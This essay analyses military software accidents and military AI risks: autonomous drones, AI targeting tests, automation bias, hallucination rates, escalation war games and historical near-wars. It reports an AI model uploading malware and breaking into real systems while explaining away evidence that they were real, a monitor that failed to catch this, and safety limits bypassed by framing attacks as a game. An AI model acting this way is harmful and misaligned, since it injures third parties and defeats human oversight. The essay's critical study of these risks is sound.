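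Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the wreckage. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. In two of them, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that anyone can buy for about $249. Its contents were unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images that the drone used for navigation and the code specifying what its makers had trained it to attack. The drone had most likely been looking for propane tanks.

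The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone as it attacked, but they do not by themselves show that it selected its own target. A cruise missile can also fly without a radio link, and it normally flies to a place that somebody chose before launch. The drone's code suggests that it did select its own target, because the code described a type of object for the software to find rather than one particular tank.

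Even so, the code shows what the drone could recognise, not what its camera saw in the last few seconds. The investigators inferred that the drone was aiming at the tanks, but most of the investigators were Ukrainian officials or specialists, and Ukraine was at war with Russia. Their explanation still seems the most likely, partly because it accounts for both the missing antennas and the software. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

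Both armies had been using a more limited kind of autonomy for two years. An operator picks a target on a screen, and software guides the drone for the last few seconds so it can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be an autonomous weapon if the investigators are right.

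The deaths may have been an accident, but only in a narrow sense. The operators launched the drone deliberately, and it seems to have searched for the kind of object its makers intended. It missed, so the explosion beside the apartment building was probably unintended. But the operators had sent a weapon they could not recall into a city, towards fuel tanks, so civilian deaths were easy to foresee. Calling the whole event an accident would make their decision look much more innocent than it was.

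We also do not know whether the software caused the miss, since a human pilot can also fly a drone into the wrong wall. A pilot with a working video link might have noticed people nearby and turned away, although a pilot willing to attack a petrol station in a city might not have cared. A direct hit on propane tanks could also have killed people.

The case shows how difficult it can be to find out afterwards what an autonomous weapon did. A drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows an operator's choice. Investigators could tell the difference in this case because they recovered an unencrypted computer. If a drone with an encrypted computer hit a foreign ship and sank with the wreckage, the other government would have much less evidence.

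### The 2023 story about a drone and its operator

A more famous story about a drone ignoring human control describes something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for refusing permission for some attacks. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to control it.

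News outlets reported Hamilton's account of a drone killing its operator as if it described a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then explained that it was a thought experiment from outside the military.

The thought experiment illustrates how software may pursue a badly chosen goal in ways nobody intended, which is a real design problem. But it provides no evidence about how actual military drones behave. The danger in Zaporizhzhia was also quite different. It came from operators apparently releasing a drone to find propane tanks with no way to stop it, not from the drone resisting them.

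### Letting chatbots choose targets

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone probably ran a narrow program trained to recognise one type of object. A general-purpose AI model can also recognise schools, ambulances and people who are surrendering, so in principle it could avoid attacking them. In November 2026 the American start-up Vals AI reported tests of whether leading American and Chinese models would do so.

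The researchers simulated autonomous combat operations and gave the models drone and satellite images. According to the news site Minval, the models chose targets almost without objection and could not reliably tell military targets from civilian ones. They often selected civilians, ambulances, wounded people and surrendering soldiers. Most continued their missions even after learning of casualties. In a scenario based on Minab, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school in 70% of cases.

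These results are a good reason not to let such models choose targets on their own. The 70% figure is weaker evidence of how the models compare with people. To test that, researchers would have to give human analysts the same images, instructions and time. A building that used to belong to a military site may look military from above to anyone without more recent information, and outdated information seems to have contributed to the real strike too.

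The figure shows that a model can make a similar mistake in a test, but not what caused the real strike in February.

The researchers found that they could easily get around the models' safety restrictions by presenting the mission as a computer game. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that selects an ambulance when told it is playing a game may behave differently when the instructions describe a real attack. But if a model refuses to attack civilians only when the attack is presented as real, anyone who writes its instructions can remove that protection with a false description.

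Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let the military use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. The tests support that refusal, since one of the company's own models repeatedly chose a school as a target. They are less informative about systems in which a model suggests targets and a person decides, because they did not measure how many bad suggestions a person would have caught.

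## What older software failures can and cannot tell us about AI

Some causes of the older accidents are likely to recur with AI, because they lay in how armed forces buy, test and use software. The older accidents are a weaker guide to the dangers that come from how AI models work. For example, an AI model could write a convincing but false report about a ship's cargo, whereas a Patriot computer could detect a missile that did not exist but could not write such a report.

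| Feature | Older military software | AI models | Do the older cases apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Displays hid faults or settings | Fluent text can hide a guess | Yes |
| Testing | Tests missed battlefield conditions | Tests miss situations that arise in use | Yes |
| Overtrust | Crews accepted wrong classifications | Users accept wrong answers | Yes |
| Tracing a fault | Engineers could usually find the rule or part | Developers may find no single cause | Partly |
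| False output | Wrong tracks, numbers and labels | Invented claims on almost any subject | Partly |
| Shared faults | Every copy of one weapon system | One model doing many different jobs | Partly |
| Speed | A system acted before its crew could step in | Rival systems might also react to each other | Partly |

Interfaces are the simplest case. The McCain's screens showed who was steering only in a small box of text, and the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship did not show readers how weak its evidence was. In both cases, people needed information that the designers had not made obvious.

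Unrealistic testing has also recurred. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The company's earlier checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. The Navy's tests of Aegis in the 1980s had a similar gap, because crews knew when an attack was coming.

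### Experiments on automation bias

Overtrust is harder to measure from accidents because investigators rarely study cases where trusting the machine did no harm. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

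Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot judge it more accurately.

But changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, because the average score in practice was only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

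*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

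They also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high. The researchers say that they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But the number of civilian rounds they analysed, 1,592, is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice:

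702 people × 5 easier rounds × 0.45 with AI advice ≈ 1,580.

The 45% therefore seems to include people who already had the right answer and simply kept it.

The finding that cadets were less easily misled looks sounder, but military training may not be the reason. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI and took part three years later. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed confidence, but in the experiment the description did not predict whether the advice was right.

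Military users may be more vulnerable than either group, because the systems they use are right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. In the experiment, the advice was often wrong, and the participants had not spent months learning to rely on it.

### How often language models invent answers

A radar fault could produce only the kinds of information the radar normally supplied, while a language model can make false statements about almost anything, often in the same tone as true ones.

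Hallucination rates differ greatly between models. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model tested, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort on the previous version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

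A rate of 51% does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The test ignores correct answers and asks what the model did with the other questions:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has a net score of 54, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers 11% wrongly and gives no full answer to the rest. Together, these figures imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. A model with the same number of right answers but a rate of 51% would get about 21 wrong.

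Developers may also revise their own published scores. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of the model's evaluation results after its launch and kept changing others. A procurement officer would need to check that a quoted score was still current.

None of these figures measures how often a chatbot would misread a cargo manifest. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, whereas the analyst's chatbot was combining documents. The armed forces would need tests that use their own kinds of documents and questions, including questions that the documents cannot answer.

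### When a model treats the real world as an exercise

In November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed exercise data as a real attack. Most of the incidents that Anthropic assessed were the reverse, with models treating real computers as part of an exercise.

According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

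In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic first took this as evidence of an honest mistake, but later concluded that the reasoning was biased. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown individual results without the earlier history, were much more likely to interpret them as coming from real systems.

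The engineering cause of the 2026 incidents was similar to that of NORAD's 1979 failure. Nothing separated the exercise from the internet, just as nothing had reliably separated NORAD's test from its live system. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and NORAD's lasting remedy was also isolation, through a separate test centre.

In 1979, officers doubted the warning within a minute because satellite data contradicted the screens. Claude Mythos 5 also had contradictory evidence, but explained it away in its reasoning.

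Anthropic also searched for the origin of this bias in the model's training and found no single root cause, whereas GAO could calculate the Patriot's clock error from the length of a binary fraction. Not all older faults were so easy to trace. Nobody could reproduce the 1979 fault, and NORAD never got the suspect chip of 1980 to fail again. With AI, investigators can rerun a model from the moment before a mistake, with different evidence each time, which nobody could do with the crew of the Vincennes.

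The models were told to attack a target, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but a military cyber unit would also tell a model to attack, and might want some of the same safeguards removed.

### The same error in many places

Older systems also had shared faults. Every Patriot with the same software had the same clock error, and the IFF problem on the Gettysburg affected Aegis ships across the fleet. But a Patriot fault was confined to Patriots, whereas a force could use the same language model to summarise intelligence, suggest targets and review code. An error in the model could then affect several parts of the force that are supposed to check one another.

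In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, warned that many autonomous weapons of the same type could fail at once. No publicly known military accident has happened this way, but Anthropic's incidents include a small example. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It attacked the same company in four separate runs, so running the model again did not guard against the mistake.

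Using a second model as a check may not help much either. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The software would not have caught Claude Mythos 5, because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that no real systems were involved. The second Patriot battery's report in 2003 was poor confirmation for a similar reason.

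A second model, like a second radar, is a real check only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Models from different companies should do better than two copies of one model, but their mistakes may not be fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same text.

Software development has the same problem. According to the National Academies, AI tools can now write nearly complete applications and the tests for them. If a model's code gets a requirement wrong, its test may get the requirement wrong in the same way, and the faulty program would pass.

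Developers can correct a fault in every system that shares a model with a single update. In 1991 the Army had to transport corrected software to each Patriot battery.

### The argument from speed

Automated systems on opposing sides could also react to each other faster than people can step in. Suppose a patrol boat turns sharply because of a software fault. A rival's uncrewed boat classifies the turn as an attack and fires, and other boats detect the shot and fire back. Each program may be following its rules, but the exchange could be over before an officer understands why the patrol boat turned. Scharre calls the extreme version of this a "flash war".

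The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. US regulators traced much of the fall to a large automated order to sell futures contracts when traders were already nervous. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, while other buyers withdrew. A five-second pause in trading on the Chicago exchange gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

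The crash shows that programs can together produce an outcome that none of their owners wanted. But as an analogy for war, it overstates the risk in some ways and understates it in others.

Markets are safer than naval confrontations in that an exchange can stop all trading at once and cancel trades afterward. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile navies have no common authority that can halt them both, and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed.

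Trading programs are connected far more closely than weapons are. They share a price feed and can complete thousands of transactions in a second. Boats have to move into range, and missiles take time to arrive and eventually run out. Leaders would also normally have to order more forces into action before a skirmish became a war. A burst of mistaken fire between uncrewed boats therefore seems much more plausible than a war that breaks out in seconds.

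Cyber operations are closer to the stock market, because programs can attack without crossing any physical distance. But current AI can still be slow enough for people to stop it. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody monitoring the network could have intervened.

For now, speed probably matters more inside each military. Using Maven, an AI targeting system, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues. A team that small has far fewer people who might notice that a target is wrong.

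### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they would escalate a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios with invasions and cyberattacks. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear escalation was a rare outlier in most of the models.

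Later experiments found much less escalation. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing geopolitical scenarios could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. In the English versions, they chose to escalate once in more than 700 valid decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the war game from an earlier study and substantially reduced escalation with two simple interventions that needed no technical changes to the models.

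In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models play against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed rivals. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model chose to give way, even when it was losing badly.

The design of the games probably explains much of the difference between one escalation in 700 decisions and nuclear use in almost every game. The 2025 experiment offered a single choice, with negotiation as one option. Payne's players faced an opponent over many turns and could choose from many threats and attacks of increasing severity.

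*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds and asked for a decision in the tenth and last, changing only the language of the prompt. The title suggests that models were less willing to launch a nuclear strike when the prompt was in Japanese. If so, a design choice with no military relevance affected the decision, which would be worrying in a real adviser.

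But only one country in that game has nuclear weapons. If it launches, it destroys its opponent and wins without suffering retaliation, so a model that launches may simply be playing well. Several models also refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, and all nine took part only when the question was posed as a move in an academic game.

A language model's behavior in a simulation is weak evidence of how a deployed system would behave. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A model that advised officers would have different instructions and information from one in a simulation, and people could reject its advice. To know whether a model played unusually aggressively, researchers would also need results from human experts playing the same game.

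When Anthropic recreated the Claude Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, newer models took harmful actions much less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in the real world. However, the original incident happened because a model treated the real world as a simulation, so the newer models' stated belief that they were in a simulation is not completely reassuring.

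### The case that AI prevents accidents

Most accidents in the older systems involved human mistakes that better software might have caught. On the Vincennes, Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing while the crew reported that it was descending. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so Kahn and colleagues are wrong to write that it identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. But a program that compared the crew's reports with the radar data could have warned Captain Rogers before he fired.

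AI could also combine clues that people overlook. A model might have detected that the two jets approaching the Gettysburg were flying like aircraft returning to their carrier, even though the IFF was unreliable. It might have found the note identifying the school in Minab. Fatigue does not impair image recognition software as it does people at the end of a night watch, and AI could check every line of a program for errors like the Patriot's.

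An experiment by Horowitz and Kahn provides some support for this. Among participants who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice. The share of correct outcomes rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, some of these mistakes could have been prevented without machine learning. On the Vincennes, a simple arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have been enough. Second, a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer accidents. If AI halves the share of targets that are wrong but helps a military attack ten times as many targets, the military will attack five times as many wrong ones.

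A fair test of whether AI reduces accidents would compare the same crews with and without it, on realistic cases that include faulty equipment and outdated records. It would count missed threats as well as mistaken attacks, because a system can avoid friendly fire by never recommending a shot. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, but there is too little public evidence to say whether AI has reduced accidents.

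### Where researchers disagree

Ding expects older software failures to be a good guide to failures of military AI. *Machine Failing* presents his theory, that involving users late in development contributes to accidents, partly as a warning about military AI. The theory fits bad interfaces and unrealistic tests well, but it fits hallucination less well, because users who try a chatbot for weeks may never encounter a rare but important false answer.

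Scharre and Horowitz worry more about how AI systems from rival countries will interact. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), they argued that governments should agree on measures to reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings even while they compete. Horowitz and Kahn are more optimistic about the people using AI, because their work suggests that education can reduce automation bias. The two positions are compatible, but trained operators will not help much if the systems leave them no time to act.

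In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay describe AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions, which is most useful when the data are good and people agree on what they want. Both conditions are often missing in war, and an enemy will try to corrupt the data. They conclude that AI makes human judgment more important. The incident with the Chinese ship supports their conclusion, because officials prevented the boarding by going back to the underlying intelligence. But even if armed forces need more human judgment, a military under pressure to save time and staff may still cut the people who supply it.

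Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, would restrict the technology itself. She argues that commercial general-purpose models do not meet the standards engineers apply to other safety-critical systems, and that developers cannot show they are safe for military targeting. Testers can check an aircraft's control software against a defined task, but a chatbot will accept almost any question. Narrow systems can also fail, as the Patriot did, but testers at least know what those systems are supposed to do. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where a model's output leads quickly to an attack, and much weaker where a model searches old files for a missed warning, because an analyst can read the file.

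## Whether accidents start wars between armed rivals

No publicly known military accident has started a war between two nuclear-armed states. Sceptics say this is because leaders start wars, and accidents at most give them an occasion to do so. Others think the rivals have mostly been lucky in the timing of their accidents.

### The case against accidental war

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can prompt a decision, but somebody still has to order the attack. Schelling concluded that governments should try to prevent accidents and also make sure that nobody has a good reason to respond to one by attacking.

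*The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024), by two former White House officials, argues that leaders go to war when they expect to gain something they cannot get peacefully, and that a mishap can serve as a pretext but not a cause. It cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found it difficult to name one that was accidental. It also points out that the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001 killed people without creating a serious possibility of war.

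Rivals have also tolerated deliberate attacks. In *Wars are not accidents* (2024), the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg notes that neither an Iranian-backed drone attack that killed three American soldiers in January 2024 nor Iran's huge missile and drone attack on Israel that April started a war. If deliberate attacks need not lead to war, an accident should be even less likely to. Israel and the United States have both fought Iran since then, but they chose to do so rather than being drawn in by an accident.

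In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century, according to the Carnegie Council: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. In a pre-emptive war, one side attacks because it believes the other is about to. If accidents often led to war by frightening leaders into striking first, there should be many such wars.

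Reiter's count is more relevant here than a later estimate that seems to contradict it. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) examined 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 and estimated that 29% of them, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. But a preventive war is an attack on a distant threat, such as a rival that is growing stronger, and Lindley's data could not separate the two kinds. He counted a war if a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it, whether or not anybody expected an imminent attack.

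Three cases are enough to show that fear of an attack can start a war. One of them began in May 1967, when the Soviet Union incorrectly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviets were mistaken or lying. Egypt sent its army into Sinai, and three weeks later Israel attacked.

The Gulf of Tonkin incident is harder to classify. On 4 August 1964, radar and sonar operators on two American destroyers reported a North Vietnamese torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Vietnam. The air strikes were a response to an error, though sceptics can fairly call the incident a pretext, since the United States was already being drawn into the war and there had been a real attack two days earlier.

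Much of the disagreement is about what "accidental war" means. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, describes it as a war that breaks out although nobody has decided to fight. By that definition, accidental wars between states hardly exist. He notes that modern research traces even the First World War, the usual example, to deliberate choices. But leaders may deliberately choose a war that they would not have chosen without an accident. Blainey's finding does not exclude such wars. Leaders also often choose badly. Lindley found that the states that started wars won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945, which he takes as a sign of growing misjudgement.

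### How an accident could lead to a decision for war

Schelling thought accidents were dangerous when striking first brought a large advantage, because waiting for better evidence was too risky for leaders who suspected an attack. Those leaders would also know that the other side was under the same pressure to strike first.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose leaders expect a war to cost them 100 units if the rival strikes first and 60 if they do. If they wait, their expected loss is 100 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival is about to attack. Striking first looks better to them once

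100 × *p* > 60, or *p* > 0.6.

If a country's forces could survive a surprise attack so well that striking first reduced its loss only from 100 to 95, its leaders would have to be 95% sure an attack was coming before striking first made sense. This is why Schelling wanted missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. He distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more crashes, for example, but it could also make a mistaken war less likely, because some bombers would survive a surprise attack and leaders would not have to rush to strike.

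On the same numbers, the timing of an accident matters. In a quiet month, leaders might put the probability of an attack at 1%. An incident would raise that to 60% only if it were about 150 times as likely to happen when the rival was attacking as when it was not. In a crisis, when leaders already put the probability at 40%, an incident only 2.25 times as likely would be enough. A stray missile that would cause a minor diplomatic problem in a quiet month could therefore give leaders a reason to attack during a crisis.

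An accident could also set off preparations that look like an attack. In a scenario described in a China Focus interview, the United States begins to mobilise after a small accident near Taiwan, and Chinese leaders conclude that they must strike first. A commentary posted by the Rising Powers Initiative warns against taking comfort from the calm outcomes of the 1999 and 2001 incidents, because neither threatened vital interests on both sides.

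Pottinger and Turpin could reply that leaders usually start wars out of optimism, not fear. That seems true, and Reiter's count supports it. But Pottinger and Turpin assume that an accident doesn't change whether a government wants war, while the leaders Schelling describes may not have wanted war until the accident changed what they believed about the other side.

In *Do Accidental Wars Happen?*, Andrew Szarejko (2021) argues that accidental wars have occurred, and cites three conflicts between the United States and Native nations: the Black Hawk War of 1832, the Cayuse War and the Hualapai War. The Black Hawk War may illustrate what he means. The Sauk leader Black Hawk had crossed the Mississippi with about a thousand people, found no allies and sent men with a white flag to a nearby militia camp. The militiamen saw other Sauk watching from a distance, suspected a trap and opened fire.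 The fighting that followed lasted all summer.

These wars are good evidence that a misunderstanding can start a fight that grows, but they are weaker evidence about great powers. In these wars, an expanding state was fighting much smaller nations, undisciplined militiamen were far from any superior who could stop them, and the government had little to fear from a war. Modern leaders can usually reach their forces, and those with nuclear-armed rivals have much to fear from a war.

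A closer parallel comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba, acting without permission from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. President Kennedy held back, but said that if the Soviets fired on more aircraft, the United States should destroy the missile sites in Cuba from the air. The sceptics are right that Kennedy chose restraint, but his next choice might have depended on whether the same Soviet officers fired again.

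### Korean Air Lines Flight 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a South Korean Boeing 747 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. The pilot fired deliberately, but Soviet commanders apparently thought the aircraft was an American spy plane.

The airliner was far off course because of a mistake with its autopilot. Soon after leaving Anchorage, the crew set it to hold a heading of 245 degrees. They should then have switched to a mode that followed the planned route. According to International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, either they never switched, or they did so when the aircraft was more than 7.5 nautical miles from the route, too far away for the system to pick it up. *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that the aircraft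 held the same heading for about five hours, until the attack. As on the McCain, the equipment worked and the crew misunderstood which mode it was in.

After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the US government knew within a day who had fired, because American and Japanese listening posts had recorded the pilot's radio transmissions. Investigators took ten years to establish why the airliner had entered Soviet airspace, because the Soviet Union had secretly recovered the flight recorders, which Russia released only after the Soviet collapse.

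Neither side told the whole truth. Soviet officials at first did not admit the attack, then claimed they had proof that the airliner was spying. Documents that Russia released in 1992 showed that this claim was a lie, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*. President Reagan told congressional leaders that there was "definite proof" of an intentional attack on a civilian aircraft. But American intelligence officials quickly concluded that the Soviets had not realised it was an airliner, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* later reported.

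Reagan was more cautious in private than in public. "We have to guard against overreaction," he told his national security adviser, according to Time. The defence secretary reportedly wanted a tougher response, but Reagan sided with the secretary of state, George Shultz. The resulting directive, the White House's *U.S. Response to Soviet Destruction of KAL Airliner* (1983), focused mainly on action by other countries. Much of that action concerned air travel. Japan and Italy, for example, suspended Soviet flights for two weeks, according to a list in the Reagan Library.

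It probably helped that the attack was over before Reagan heard of it. He had no reason to think that more Soviet attacks were coming, and he could win a propaganda victory without using force. But relations between the two countries worsened further.

### A Russian missile near a British aircraft, 2022

On 29 September 2022, seven months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a British RC-135 surveillance aircraft in international airspace over the Black Sea. One fighter released a missile. The British aircraft, which can carry a crew of about 30, was unharmed.

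Britain suspended the flights and complained to the Russian defence ministry, which blamed a technical malfunction in its reply on 10 October. Ten days later Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Parliament that Britain agreed, based on its own analysis, and did not consider the incident a deliberate escalation. The flights resumed with fighter escorts.

The incident may have been much more serious than it first appeared. American documents leaked in 2023 called it a near shootdown. That September the BBC reported, citing Western defence sources who knew of intercepted Russian communications, that one pilot had mistaken an ambiguous message from a ground controller for permission to fire. His first missile reportedly missed and a second fell off the wing, while the other Russian pilot swore at him for shooting. If so, the cause was a misunderstood message, much as in 2003, when an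 officer said "ready" and a Patriot battery fired, killing Nathan White.

The British government did not confirm or deny the BBC's account, but said it had wanted to avoid unnecessary escalation. If Britain already had the intercepts in October 2022, it probably accepted the malfunction story deliberately, to let both governments drop the matter. That would have been much harder if the missile had hit. Britain would have had about 30 dead and could have asked its NATO allies for help, and the argument about whether one pilot had misheard an order would have been public.

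### An Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometres across Pakistani territory in under four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

Pakistan's air force tracked the missile throughout its flight. India did not use the two countries' military hotline to explain, and Pakistan announced the incident the following evening. India admitted the launch only on 11 March, two days after it happened. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable.

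In August India dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors plugged in. As in the Russian case, the government had first blamed the equipment, but the fuller explanation involved what people had done.

Pakistan called India's explanation simplistic and demanded a joint investigation, which it never got. Its prime minister, Imran Khan, said Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint. In a report that Pakistan did not confirm, Bloomberg said Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to fire at India but held back because an early assessment suggested something was wrong.

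The missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 did not look much like an attack. It was alone, carried no warhead and landed near a town of no obvious military importance, and the border had been fairly quiet for a year. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days, and India reportedly fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. If an Indian crew had launched one by mistake during that fighting, Pakistani officers would have had very little reason to think it was an accident.

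### A Russian jet and an American drone, 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27s harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea for more than half an hour. They repeatedly flew in front of it and dumped fuel on it. Then one of the jets hit the drone's propeller, and the American operators brought the drone down in the sea.

The United States announced the collision the same day. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. Two days later the Pentagon released video from the drone. It shows a jet approaching while releasing fuel, and then the picture breaks up. When the picture returns, one of the drone's propeller blades is bent.

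General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the harassment was intentional but that he did not yet know whether the collision was. Russia gave the pilots awards, though it seems unlikely that a pilot would risk his own aircraft by ramming a propeller on purpose.

The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by phone the next day. The United States protested, summoned the Russian ambassador and continued its flights, though reportedly farther from Crimea. It had lost an expensive aircraft but no people, and had spent the previous year trying to help Ukraine without fighting Russia directly.

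### What the four accidents have in common

| Accident | Deaths | First official explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean airliner, 1983 | 269 | No admission; later, a spy flight | Condemnation and flight bans |
| British aircraft, 2022 | 0 | Technical malfunction, after 11 days | Fighter escorts |
| Indian missile, 2022 | 0 | Technical malfunction, after 2 days | Protest and demand for a joint inquiry |
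| American drone, 2023 | 0 | Denial of contact, same day | Protest and release of video |

A quick and honest admission does not seem to have been necessary. The Soviet Union lied for years about the worst of the four, and Russia never admitted hitting the drone. An explanation may help mainly by giving the other government something it can accept in public if it already wants to avoid a fight. Britain wanted to avoid one and accepted an explanation that may have been false.

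Clear attribution helped more. In all four cases the affected government knew roughly what had happened from its own radar, radio intercepts or cameras, so it did not have to imagine something worse. But clear attribution can also make escalation more likely, because a government that knows who fired has one less excuse for doing nothing.

Deaths increase the pressure to retaliate, and chance was a large part of why nobody died in the three recent cases. The airliner case shows that even 269 deaths need not lead to military retaliation, but the passengers were civilians of many nationalities. The deaths of a similar number of American sailors might have led to it.

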